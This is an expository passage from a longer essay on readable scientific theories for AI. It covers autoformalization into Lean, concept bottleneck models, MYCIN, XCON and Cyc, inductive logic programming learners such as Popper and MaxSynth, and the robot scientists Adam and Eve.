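Newer models do much better. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and repair its own errors, produced valid Lean for 87 percent of the statements. Two AI judges accepted only 58 percent as having the right meaning, and human reviewers agreed with most of the rejections. With access to Lean's error messages, systems produced many more valid translations, but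 the judges rejected nearly half of the extra ones.

With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid Lean for 94 and 96 percent of the statements, respectively. A judge rejected 54 of these translations, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rejections more closely and found real errors in only four, though this meant Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work. The translations the judge accepted were not reviewed and may contain more errors, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, the best models now seem to rarely mistranslate carefully worded mathematics. A grower's notes would be harder to translate, because their wording often fits more than one formula.

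The errors that remain can be hard to spot. One textbook statement was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The GPT-5.2 agent's translation follows the wording closely. But some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's mathematics library defines the "inverse" of such a matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers scored the translation 10, 5 and 2.

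Software specifications fail in similar ways. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a requirement to sort a list, which someone formalizes as "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a verifier will prove that it does. To catch such errors, they had one model describe each formal statement in English without being given the requirement, and a second model compare the description with the requirement. Averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements, this got 88 to 93 percent right, depending on the formal language, compared with 80 to 84 percent for a single model given both the requirement and the formal statement.

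A model sometimes translates an English sentence into a formal statement that means something else. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models that were given both an English requirement and a faulty program. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. When a specification wrongly accepted a faulty program, it was usually because the model had followed the program's mistake.

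*FaithformBench* (2026) found signs of the reverse problem in Goedel, a model trained for formal mathematics, which often seemed to correct false statements while translating them. This might help someone who wants a theorem to prove. But a Scientist AI has to record what the Flat Earth Society actually claims, and correcting the claim would make the record false.

### The accuracy cost of named concepts

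Even a perfect translation is of little use if the theory's vocabulary lacks words needed for a prediction. Researchers can measure the effect of these gaps with concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks that must make predictions through named concepts. For example, the first stage takes a photograph of a bird and scores a list of concepts such as "black wings". The second stage predicts the species from those scores alone, often with a simple weighted sum. If the first stage gets the wings wrong, a person can correct the score and see how the prediction changes.

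*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tried this on grading arthritis in knee x-rays and identifying 200 bird species, and reported accuracy competitive with ordinary networks. The bird result still holds, but newer tests show it doesn't generalize. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared several bottleneck models with an unrestricted network on three sets of photographs. Some of the bottleneck models pass on only a yes or no for each concept, while others pass on richer numerical scores.

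| Photographs | Yes-or-no concepts | Numerical concept scores | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Animals and objects (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Everyday objects (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

In the second row, the yes-or-no models recognized the concepts with 98 percent accuracy. They failed because the list had only 40 concepts, all coarse parts, for 158 classes that share many of those parts. Even a model given the true concepts reached only about 12 percent accuracy on the classes. The models with numerical scores did far better, which was possible only because their scores leaked information beyond the named concepts.

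How much accuracy a bottleneck loses also depends on the network that supplies the image features. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) compared bottlenecks with a simple classifier that used the same network's vectors directly. With an older network, the bottleneck scored 85 percent against the classifier's 91 percent on a hundred kinds of object, and 35 percent against 47 percent on 365 kinds of scene. With the strongest network they tried, the gap on objects shrank to 96.1 percent against 96.6 percent.

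In these models the designers choose the concepts first. In *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), software instead finds recurring patterns inside a network, keeps the ones a task needs, and names them last. On six image tasks, the resulting models used an average of about 145 patterns each and matched an unrestricted model or came within two points of it. One pattern responded to toothed chains, which helped to identify chainsaws. Three of the easier tasks needed 27 patterns or fewer to reach 90 percent of the model's full accuracy. Skin lesions needed 135, which Stammer and colleagues attribute partly to the weak model that guided the selection. They also recommend that a person check the names, since automatic labels can be wrong.

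Predicting through readable concepts can therefore lose almost none of the accuracy or nearly all of it. The loss depends largely on whether someone has, or can find, words for what distinguishes the cases.

### Regularities that resist description

Some regularities may be impossible to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s that people can recognize a familiar face among thousands but usually can't explain how. A description such as "brown eyes, narrow nose, high forehead" fits many people. Face-recognition networks turn each photograph into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers and compare the lists. One sentence could describe this procedure, but it would leave out what distinguishes one person from another.

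It is hard to show that a regularity has no short description, because the right terms may not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues give chemistry as an example of how new terms help. Quantum physics covers large molecules in principle, but the calculations are too demanding, so scientists use the more approximate concepts of chemistry. A Scientist AI with limited computing power should come to favor theories of this kind for the same reason, but people may or may not understand its new concepts.

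A Scientist AI could put complicated numerical formulas into a theory before turning to its last resort, the parameters of a specialized predictor. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a theory would still be much easier to interpret than one large network, because it would be divided into separate causes and effects. They also expect it to predict at least as well as the network.

The argument about interpretation is fairly convincing, and it also applies to the last resort. Suppose a theory of who left the greenhouse door open includes "Anna went in at noon" as a cause of the camera's image, and an opaque face recognizer supplies the probability of that image. The grower couldn't follow how the recognizer works, but could see which link in the theory depends on it and test the recognizer on photographs of known people. The grower would need such tests to find the recognizer's errors, because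 reading the theory wouldn't reveal them.

The claim about accuracy is more speculative. Tapli and colleagues discuss an existing method, similar to the last resort, in which designers add unnamed channels alongside a model's named concepts to recover lost accuracy. They object that part of the prediction then no longer depends on anything a person can understand. Clearly marking a theory's opaque parts would at least let readers know where this happens, but if the predictions came to depend mostly on those parts, the readable remainder would explain very little.

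### Languages that machines learn for themselves

A system can also learn a language of its own. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, trained the Neural Theorizer on pairs of images, one from before a change and one from after, with no words or labels. Its theory of each change is a short program, a sequence of symbols from a fixed set. One network compares the current state with the target image and picks a symbol. A second network carries out the change the symbol stands for. These steps repeat until the result is close enough to the target.

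Many programs could explain the same pair of images, so training favors short ones. It selects the number of steps k that minimizes

λᵏ × (error after k steps)

where λ is a number greater than 1. If λ were 1.2, a third step would be worth adding only if it cut the error by more than a sixth.

Baek and colleagues test whether a program captures something general by inferring it from one pair of images and running it on another starting image that underwent the same change. They report that programs transferred in this way, and that the system combined its symbols into programs longer than any it had needed in training.

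The symbols have no meaning in advance. Symbol 14 means whatever the second network does when it receives it. Baek and colleagues illustrate the idea with steps such as "rotate", "left" and "paint", but people built those operations into the data. On other data, a symbol might stand for a change that takes a paragraph to describe, or for two changes that people would consider unrelated.

Such a theory is still partly readable. A person can see that a program has three steps and uses the same symbol twice. Training also pushes every intermediate state to correspond to a possible image, so a person can view the result of each step as a picture. A person could also run symbol 14 on many images, guess what it does and name it, much as Stammer and colleagues name their patterns after finding them.

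Carter (2026), in *The Legibility Problem*, expects AI systems to express scientific discoveries in concepts that don't match human ones. People can benefit from things they don't fully understand. Carter gives the example of the diabetes drug metformin, which millions have taken over more than 70 years without scientists fully knowing how it works. But metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, and Carter worries that discoveries nobody can interpret will go unused. One proposed remedy is software that translates between human and machine science. Its translations would be harder to check than translations into Lean, where human reviewers could read both languages, because reviewers would have to work out what each symbol in a machine-only language means from what it does.

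## Writing the theory by hand: expert systems and Cyc

From the 1970s onward, researchers wrote theories by hand, interviewing specialists and typing what they learned into computers as rules. These programs, called expert systems, left a long record of how well readable theories work and how hard they are to maintain.

### One rule in MYCIN

MYCIN was a Stanford University program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes an early version with 200 rules. By 1978 the program had almost 500. It stored each rule as code and could translate it into English. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces Rule 37, which has four conditions: the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain), it is rod-shaped, it can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient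 did not catch it in the hospital. If all four hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

MYCIN worked backward from a goal, a procedure known as backward chaining. It began with the rule for choosing a treatment, whose first condition is that some organism needs treating. To check that condition, it searched for rules that could settle it, then for rules that could settle those rules' conditions, and so on. It prompted the doctor directly for laboratory results, and for other facts only when its rules couldn't supply them.

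The doctor could type WHY instead of answering a question. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in the hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN displayed Rule 37, with three conditions marked as established and the fourth still open. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN displayed the rule that would use the organism's family to help identify it. The doctor then typed HOW to see where two of the established facts had come from. MYCIN had inferred the one about oxygen from Rule 27, and the doctor had entered the stain in answer to question 11. These explanations were faithful because MYCIN displayed the same rules it was using to reach its conclusions.

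The 0.8 in Rule 37 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) through 0 (no evidence either way) to +1 (certain). To apply a rule, MYCIN took the lowest certainty factor among the conditions and multiplied it by the rule's own. In this consultation the fact about oxygen had a certainty factor of 0.8. If the doctor was certain of the other three conditions, Rule 37 would give its conclusion 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with 0.5, MYCIN would combine the two:

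0.64 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.82

### Ten cases of meningitis

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight experts from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one set came from a computer.

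| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where most experts accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
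| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the highest-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the study is better evidence that it matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. The experts also disagreed with each other. In all three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many of the experts preferred two drugs.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small sample, and they measured experts' opinions of the treatments, not how the treatments would have affected patients. But the study was carefully designed, and it shows that a few hundred handwritten rules could produce specialist-level advice on a narrow problem. It didn't test whether a doctor could catch MYCIN's mistakes by reading the rules.

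### What the rules left out

MYCIN's success suggested that its rules could also teach medical students. William Clancey, a member of the project, built a tutoring program around them and found that they explained surprisingly little. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives this example: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule is easy to read but omits the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can also see when to break the rule, such as when the infection might kill the child. Wallis and Shortliffe likewise note that a rule for giving two drugs together doesn't state that they work better in combination.

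The order of the conditions in a rule also contained a strategy that nobody had written down. One rule links alcoholism to certain causes of meningitis. Its conditions, in order, are that the infection is meningitis, that the only evidence about the organism is circumstantial, that the meningitis is bacterial, that the patient is over 17, and that the patient is an alcoholic. The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, but it determined what MYCIN investigated first. The age condition was there so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic.

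The order of the rules mattered too. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them in. So the true answer to "Why did you ask about alcohol before steroids?" was often that one rule had a lower number than another. MYCIN couldn't give that answer, because WHY showed only the rule in use and the goal it served.

Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had reported that specialists could easily update and correct MYCIN's knowledge, but Clancey found that reorganizing the rules to make the strategy explicit took many hours with the people who wrote them, who had to help work out what particular conditions were for. Some terms had also drifted in meaning. "Significance" had come to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. Because the program kept giving good advice, such confusion could go unnoticed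 until someone tried to change a rule.

Recording the reasons for the rules would have helped only up to a point. Doctors often couldn't say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave a reason slowly and tentatively. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, concludes that such justifications are written after the fact and help people interpret and improve a rule, but don't prove it correct.

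### What does 0.8 mean?

The certainty factors were even harder to interpret than the rules. Shortliffe presents them as an alternative to conditional probability, but the original definition, by Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, used probabilities. When evidence e supports a hypothesis h, the certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

CF = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

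A certainty factor measures a change in belief, so ranking diagnoses by it can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a test result raises the probability of a common infection from 0.50 to 0.55 and that of a rare one from 0.05 to 0.40. The common infection is still more likely, but its certainty factor is 0.10, compared with 0.37 for the rare one. J. Barclay Adams pointed out this kind of reversal in 1976.

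A separate problem is that MYCIN's formula for combining rules ignores how the clues are related. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 0.1 and two clues each have a certainty factor of 0.5. By the definition, either clue alone raises the probability to 0.55. The formula combines the two factors into 0.75, which corresponds to a probability of 0.775. That is too high if the clues always occur together, because the second then adds nothing and the probability should stay at 0.55. It is too low if the clues are independent, both in patients with the disease and in patients without it, because Bayes' rule then gives 0.93.

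David Heckerman showed in 1986 that the definition and the formula are inconsistent, and proposed a different definition that fits the formula. Under his definition, a certainty factor of 0.8 means that the evidence is five times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Combining two rules then means multiplying these ratios, which is correct if the clues are independent in the sense above. Medical clues often aren't independent. Fever and chills, for example, tend to occur together.

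Clancey adds that in rules about causes of disease, the number usually also reflected how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A 0.8 might therefore mark a likely disease or a less likely one that would be dangerous to miss. MYCIN's good results suggest that treatment decisions in those ten cases didn't depend on exact probabilities, not that the arithmetic was correct. This may be because one antibiotic often covers several possible organisms.

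### XCON and the cost of change

XCON checked customers' orders for computers, added missing parts and worked out how everything would fit together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which began using it in 1980. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that it had grown to about 6,200 rules in seven years and that roughly half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to modify.

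Much of that change came from new products, and any program that described them would have needed updating. The changes were hard to make mainly because of how rules interacted. XCON worked forward from the order, and at each step any rule whose conditions matched could run. When several matched, the programming language chose among them, partly by preferring rules with more specific conditions. Someone who added a rule with one extra condition could therefore stop an older rule from running without editing it, and a person could read both rules without noticing the problem. Digital's engineers responded with a new way of writing rules that made the order of decisions explicit, much as Clancey had done with MYCIN.

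### Cyc

Expert systems also lacked common sense. MYCIN, for example, had rules for diagnosing meningitis but no everyday knowledge about people. In 1984 Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that such programs were missing. Lenat (1995) explains that this seemed to require so much manual work because a computer needs common sense to understand text, but would have to understand text to pick up common sense by reading. His solution was to "prime the pump" by writing a million axioms by hand, after which the machine could learn more for itself.

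*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff found things to write. They took passages of text and looked for what the writer had assumed the reader knew. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the wet head belongs to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then generalized as far as they could, so "Different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts". With 10,000 kinds of living things, stating that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair, would take on the order of a hundred million rules. The staff instead used one rule, which assumes that two groups don't overlap unless one is a subgroup of the other.

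The staff wrote these statements in CycL, a logical language that goes beyond first-order logic. CycL can express statements about other statements, including what one person hopes another believes. In ordinary logical notation, the rule that people love their children is:

∀x ∀y (is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y) → loves(x, y))

Nearly all the rules are true only by default, so Cyc can't treat its conclusions as proven. It collects arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. Lenat and Marcus give an example in which most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc concludes that Fred from Vitoria probably speaks Basque, because the more specific argument takes precedence.

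Statements in Cyc belong to contexts called microtheories, of which about 10,000 have names. Jedi exist in the Star Wars microtheory but not in the real-world one. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a single theory containing both claims would imply every statement. Cyc as a whole can be inconsistent as long as each microtheory is consistent. Microtheories also keep statements short, since those in a microtheory for 2023 needn't mention the year. But a reader has to know which microtheory a statement is in, and Cyc needs more rules to determine which conclusions carry over from one microtheory to another.

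### How Cyc avoids its own logic

Because CycL is so expressive, a general theorem prover for it is extremely slow, so Lenat's team added special-purpose reasoners, 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One balances chemical equations. Another uses a table of locations prepared in advance to answer questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until the team noticed that more than a million consecutive queries to it had timed out. They turned it off around 2013, and Lenat reports that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

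Cyc lets people state almost anything, but it draws only the conclusions that one of its special reasoners can reach in the time allowed. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc overcomes the tradeoff between expressiveness and speed, but it would be more accurate to say that it gets both by missing some conclusions. A reader who finds two statements in Cyc can't assume that it will ever combine them. Many of the reasoners also work from their own copies of the statements, in formats designed for speed, so an auditor has to trust that each copy matches the CycL version.

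### The dispute over Cyc

Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc took 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of handwritten assertions. Liu's April 2025 essay, *Cyc*, gives 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million. If a person-year is 2,000 hours, 30 million assertions took an average of eight minutes each. Lenat and Marcus say that people checked every assertion for correctness, generality and context. At that pace, many of the assertions must have been simple, or software must have done much of the work.

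The case for Cyc is that it can show every step of an argument and the source of every fact in it. Lenat and Marcus describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic that started from statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of causes behind each link. One chain ran from a mutation through about ten steps to early osteoporosis, and one of those steps predicted that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D. Researchers could check predictions like this, which the correlation alone would not have given them, against patient records. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes another project with the clinic, in which Cyc was to find patients for clinical studies and explain its choices.

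In an essay quoted in Tsai (2025), *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu concludes that Cyc failed. Liu recalls Lenat's prediction that Cyc would eventually learn by reading and run its own scientific experiments, and says the promised breakthrough never came. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the response outside Lenat's company as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. But Marcus (2023), in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, quotes a researcher who considers Cyc the most expressive knowledge base in existence. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), more than 30 researchers say they want to build a new general-purpose resource in the spirit of Cyc.

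Much of this disagreement comes from addressing different questions. Liu judges Cyc against Lenat's goal of general intelligence, and on that question the evidence clearly supports Liu. Neither side has the data to settle the narrower question of whether Cyc is a trustworthy reasoner. The figures for assertions, labor and reasoners measure only what went into the system. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long in seconds, but they give no error rate for them. The error rate matters because the rules hold only by default. If each of a hundred steps were 99 percent reliable and errors were independent, the whole argument would hold only about 37 percent of the time. MYCIN was tested on only ten cases, but that is a better test than anything Lenat and Marcus report for Cyc.

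### What language models can fix

Some of these failures came from writing everything by hand, which was slow and expensive. It left gaps wherever nobody thought to write a rule, and busy rule writers didn't record their reasons. Language models can now do much of this work, and programs that learn rules from examples can also reduce the need for handwriting. When Lenat and Marcus had GPT-3 translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL, it mistakenly made a date the thing that touched the object. The best current models make far fewer such errors, at least with the carefully worded mathematics discussed earlier. They can also supply the reason behind the tetracycline rule in seconds, though Clancey's later warning applies to their explanations too.

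Other failures came from having thousands or millions of readable statements that affect one another. A new rule in XCON could keep an old one from taking effect. MYCIN's terms took on extra meanings, and Cyc's assertions have consequences that its reasoners will never derive. Language models don't remove these problems and could make them worse by adding statements faster than anyone can review them. A person who spent one minute on each of Cyc's 30 million assertions would need about 250 working years to check them individually, and would still not have checked how they affect one another.

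Cyc's tools alerted authors when a new assertion seemed to contradict an existing one, and a language model could probably search for such conflicts more thoroughly. But Lenat's company found that larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent, and a large group of AI agents writing one theory might have the same trouble. Whoever writes the rules, someone also has to test the conclusions the rules produce together, as Yu and colleagues did with MYCIN.

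## Learning logical rules from examples

Inductive logic programming replaces much of the handwriting with search. The user still supplies background knowledge, such as which trays got salt, but gives the computer examples instead of rules. Positive examples are cases where the thing to be explained happened (trays that wilted), and negative examples are cases where it didn't (trays that stayed healthy). If B is the background knowledge, the learner looks for a hypothesis H, a set of rules, that meets two conditions:

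- B and H together entail every positive example.
- B and H together entail no negative example.

A rule covers an example if the rule and the background knowledge B together entail it, meaning that the example follows logically from them. A hypothesis H that meets both conditions can still be false. As Muggleton and De Raedt (1994) note in *Inductive Logic Programming*, induction produces statements that don't have to follow from what the learner was given.

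Cropper and Dumančić report that these learners can often work from a few examples, sometimes only one, because the background knowledge already gives them much of what they need, including the predicates for writing the rules. A learner with no predicate for shade therefore can't discover that shade matters.

### General and specific rules

Even a small vocabulary allows an enormous number of rules. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) gives a formula for the maximum number of possible rules. With ten background relations that each link two things, five variables, and up to four conditions per rule, there are about four billion possible rules and about 8 × 10¹⁸ pairs of rules.

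Learners handle this by ordering hypotheses from general to specific. "Salted trays wilt" is more general than "salted, unshaded trays wilt" because it covers every tray the longer rule covers and possibly others. Adding a condition to a rule makes the rule more specific, while adding a rule to a theory makes the theory more general, since the new rule can only add to what the theory covers.

To compare two rules, a program usually checks whether one subsumes the other, which means that substituting for the variables in the first rule turns it into part of the second. For example, `wilts(T) :- salted(T)` subsumes `wilts(X) :- salted(X), unshaded(X)`, because replacing T with X gives the second rule without the condition `unshaded(X)`. A rule entails every rule it subsumes, but it can also entail rules it doesn't subsume. "If a tray wilts, the next tray wilts" entails "if a tray wilts, the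 tray two places along wilts", but only by applying the first rule twice, which a substitution can't do. Programs use subsumption anyway because they can always determine whether it holds, though sometimes slowly, while no procedure can always determine whether one rule entails another.

### Progol and Metagol

Muggleton (1995), in *Inverse Entailment and Progol*, describes a learner that narrows the search by starting from a single positive example. Progol gathers everything the background knowledge implies about that example into one long rule, the most specific clause. If tray 3 was salted, unshaded, in a clay pot and on the top shelf, the clause would be:

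`wilts(T) :- salted(T), unshaded(T), clay_pot(T), top_shelf(T)`

Progol then considers only rules that subsume this one. Here, those rules contain some, all or none of the four conditions, which gives 16 candidates. Progol looks for the candidate with the greatest compression, which Imperial College London describes as a trade-off between the rule's length and the errors it makes. It then sets aside the positive examples that the rule covers and starts again from one of the remaining positive examples.

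Cropper and Morel say learners that build a theory this way, one rule at a time, are often efficient but tend to find rules that are too specific and struggle with recursive programs. The earlier program for finding the last item of a list is recursive because one of its two rules refers to the program itself.

Metagol, a later system, uses a method called meta-interpretive learning. The user provides metarules, which are templates with blanks for the predicates. One common template is `P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B)`. Metagol tries to prove the positive examples, and where a proof needs a rule that doesn't exist yet, it fills in a template and keeps the result. It can also fill a blank with a predicate that appears nowhere in the background knowledge and then learn rules that define it. This is predicate invention. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language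 Models*, give the standard example, in which a learner that knows only about mothers and fathers has to define "grandparent":

```
grandparent(X,Z) :- inv(X,Y), inv(Y,Z)
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y)
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y)
```

The invented predicate `inv` means "parent". Without it, the definition would take four rules, one for each combination of mother and father. Metagol's drawback is that the user has to know which templates to provide, and a missing one can make the right answer impossible to express.

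### Popper on the trays

Cropper and Morel's own system, Popper, needs no templates. They named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. The system repeats three stages. First, a constraint solver generates a hypothesis, trying shorter ones before longer ones. Then Prolog, a logic programming language, tests the hypothesis on the examples. If the hypothesis fails, the system derives constraints from the failure that stop the solver from generating others that must fail for the same reason.

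Take the grower's twelve trays, but leave out the one unsalted tray that wilted. That leaves four wilted trays, all salted and unshaded, and seven healthy ones. Suppose the background knowledge records which trays are salted, shaded and unshaded. These three predicates can form seven different rules about a single tray, and so 127 different sets of rules. Popper might proceed like this:

| Rule tested | Wilted trays covered (of 4) | Healthy trays covered (of 7) | What Popper discards | Hypotheses left (of 127) |
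|---|---|---|---|---|
| `wilts(T) :- shaded(T)` | 0 | 4 | Every hypothesis with a rule that requires shade | 7 |
| `wilts(T) :- salted(T)` | 4 | 2 | Every hypothesis that includes this rule | 3 |
| `wilts(T) :- unshaded(T)` | 4 | 3 | Every hypothesis that includes this rule | 1 |
| `wilts(T) :- salted(T), unshaded(T)` | 4 | 0 | Nothing, because the rule succeeds | 1 |

The shade rule misses wilted trays, and extra conditions can't fix that, because trays that are both shaded and salted are still shaded. Popper therefore discards the rule's specialisations. Since the rule covers no wilted trays at all, neither it nor any stricter version would add anything useful to a larger theory, so Popper discards those theories too. (It doesn't take this shortcut with recursive theories, whose rules depend on each other.)

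The salt rule has the opposite problem, because it covers two healthy trays. Adding more rules would still leave those trays covered, so Popper discards the salt rule's generalisations. It keeps the specialisations, because another condition might exclude the healthy trays. The same reasoning applies to the rule for unshaded trays. The only hypothesis left is H1, "salted, unshaded trays wilt", which passes the test.

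Cropper and Morel prove that Popper always finds a smallest hypothesis that fits, provided one exists within the limits the user sets. Some of their experiments had about 10¹⁶ possible rules, far too many to list.

### When no exact rule exists

The missing tray was unsalted and unshaded, and it wilted. Three other unsalted, unshaded trays stayed healthy. The background knowledge describes all four identically, so any rule that covers the wilted tray also covers the three healthy ones. With the missing tray back among the examples, no set of rules in this language can fit them all, and the original Popper would search until it ran out of hypotheses and return nothing.

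More detailed notes might make the learned theory worse. If the grower had recorded each tray's shelf, pot and supplier, some combination of these would probably pick out the odd tray by chance. A learner that must fit every example would add that combination to its theory.

Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, address this with MaxSynth, a version of Popper that allows errors but charges for them. It minimizes a simple form of description length:

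cost = size of the hypothesis + healthy trays covered + wilted trays missed

The size is the number of predicates in the rules, counting repeats, so H1 has a size of 3. For the full set of twelve trays, the costs are:

| Hypothesis | Size | Healthy trays covered | Wilted trays missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, salted and unshaded | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| H2, unshaded | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| H3, salted | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
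| H1 plus a rule for the odd tray alone | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| No rules at all | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

H1 has the lowest score, but only by one point. If the grower had salted two unshaded trays instead of four, having no rules would score 3 and H1 would still score 4, so MaxSynth would learn no rules. The formula also gives an extra condition the same penalty as a wrong prediction, and there is no deep reason to weight them equally.

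Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, compared this formula with six alternatives on more than 1,000 tasks. None was consistently best. Minimizing errors alone and minimizing MaxSynth's cost did best overall, but MaxSynth's cost did poorly when there were few positive examples, as with the trays. Preferring smaller hypotheses sometimes improved and sometimes worsened predictions on new cases. The learner always found the best hypothesis by each measure, so a poor search can't explain these results.

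A more careful scoring method can help when examples are scarce or one-sided. If a grower reports only wilted trays, MaxSynth's best-scoring rule is "everything wilts", which is short and makes no errors. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, use a Bayesian score that also accounts for how many possible examples a rule covers. "Everything wilts" then scores badly, because if it were true, it would be a remarkable coincidence that every reported tray was salted and unshaded. Their scoring method outperformed MaxSynth's by about 9 percentage points when all the examples were positive and 26 when all were negative. They found no significant difference on ordinary tasks or on tasks where they deliberately mislabeled some examples.

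### Adam and Eve

The best-known laboratory test of machine-made logical hypotheses is Adam, a robot finished at the end of 2005. Adam studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that the yeast contained certain enzymes but not which genes encoded them. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes how Adam proposed candidate genes by combining a logical model of yeast metabolism with a database of genes and a search for similar genes in other organisms. Each hypothesis was a statement such as "gene G encodes enzyme E". Adam was filling gaps in an existing theory, a process called abduction, rather than learning general rules like H1.

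Combined with the rest of the theory, such a statement leads to predictions that can be tested. If G encodes E, and yeast needs E to make some nutrient, then yeast without G should grow poorly, and adding the nutrient should help. Adam grew strains that each lacked one gene, with and without added nutrients, and compared their growth. According to *Representation of research hypotheses*, Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments a day. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design for uncovering biological networks* reports that the system chose experiments to keep down the total cost of finding the genes, and used each result to update its model without human help.

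In 2009 Ross King and colleagues reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes. The growth measurements supported 12 hypotheses with no previous evidence. Slower growth is indirect evidence, since losing a gene can slow yeast down for other reasons. The researchers therefore also ran experiments by hand, which confirmed Adam's conclusion that three particular genes encode one of the enzymes. Adam also left an unusually complete record. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* notes that robot scientists produce detailed descriptions of their investigations as they work, so a reader can trace a conclusion back to the hypothesis and experiments behind it.

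Eve, Adam's successor, screens a library of compounds for potential drugs, retests the promising ones, learns how chemical structure relates to activity, and uses this to choose what to test next. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs against neglected tropical diseases* reports that the cancer compound TNP-470 strongly inhibits an enzyme that a malaria parasite needs to grow. Eve's screening also picked out triclosan, a common antibacterial. *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target for the antimalarial action of triclosan* describes follow-up tests in yeast engineered to depend on either the human or the parasite version of the enzyme. Triclosan blocked the parasite versions, including those resistant to an existing malaria drug, but not the human one.

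Adam is better evidence than Eve for the value of readable theories. Eve's conclusion that triclosan inhibits an enzyme is as easy to read as anything Adam proposed. But Eve chose compounds using statistical models of structure and activity, which a chemist couldn't check by reading them, as they could with Adam's model of metabolism.

### Larger rules and neural learners

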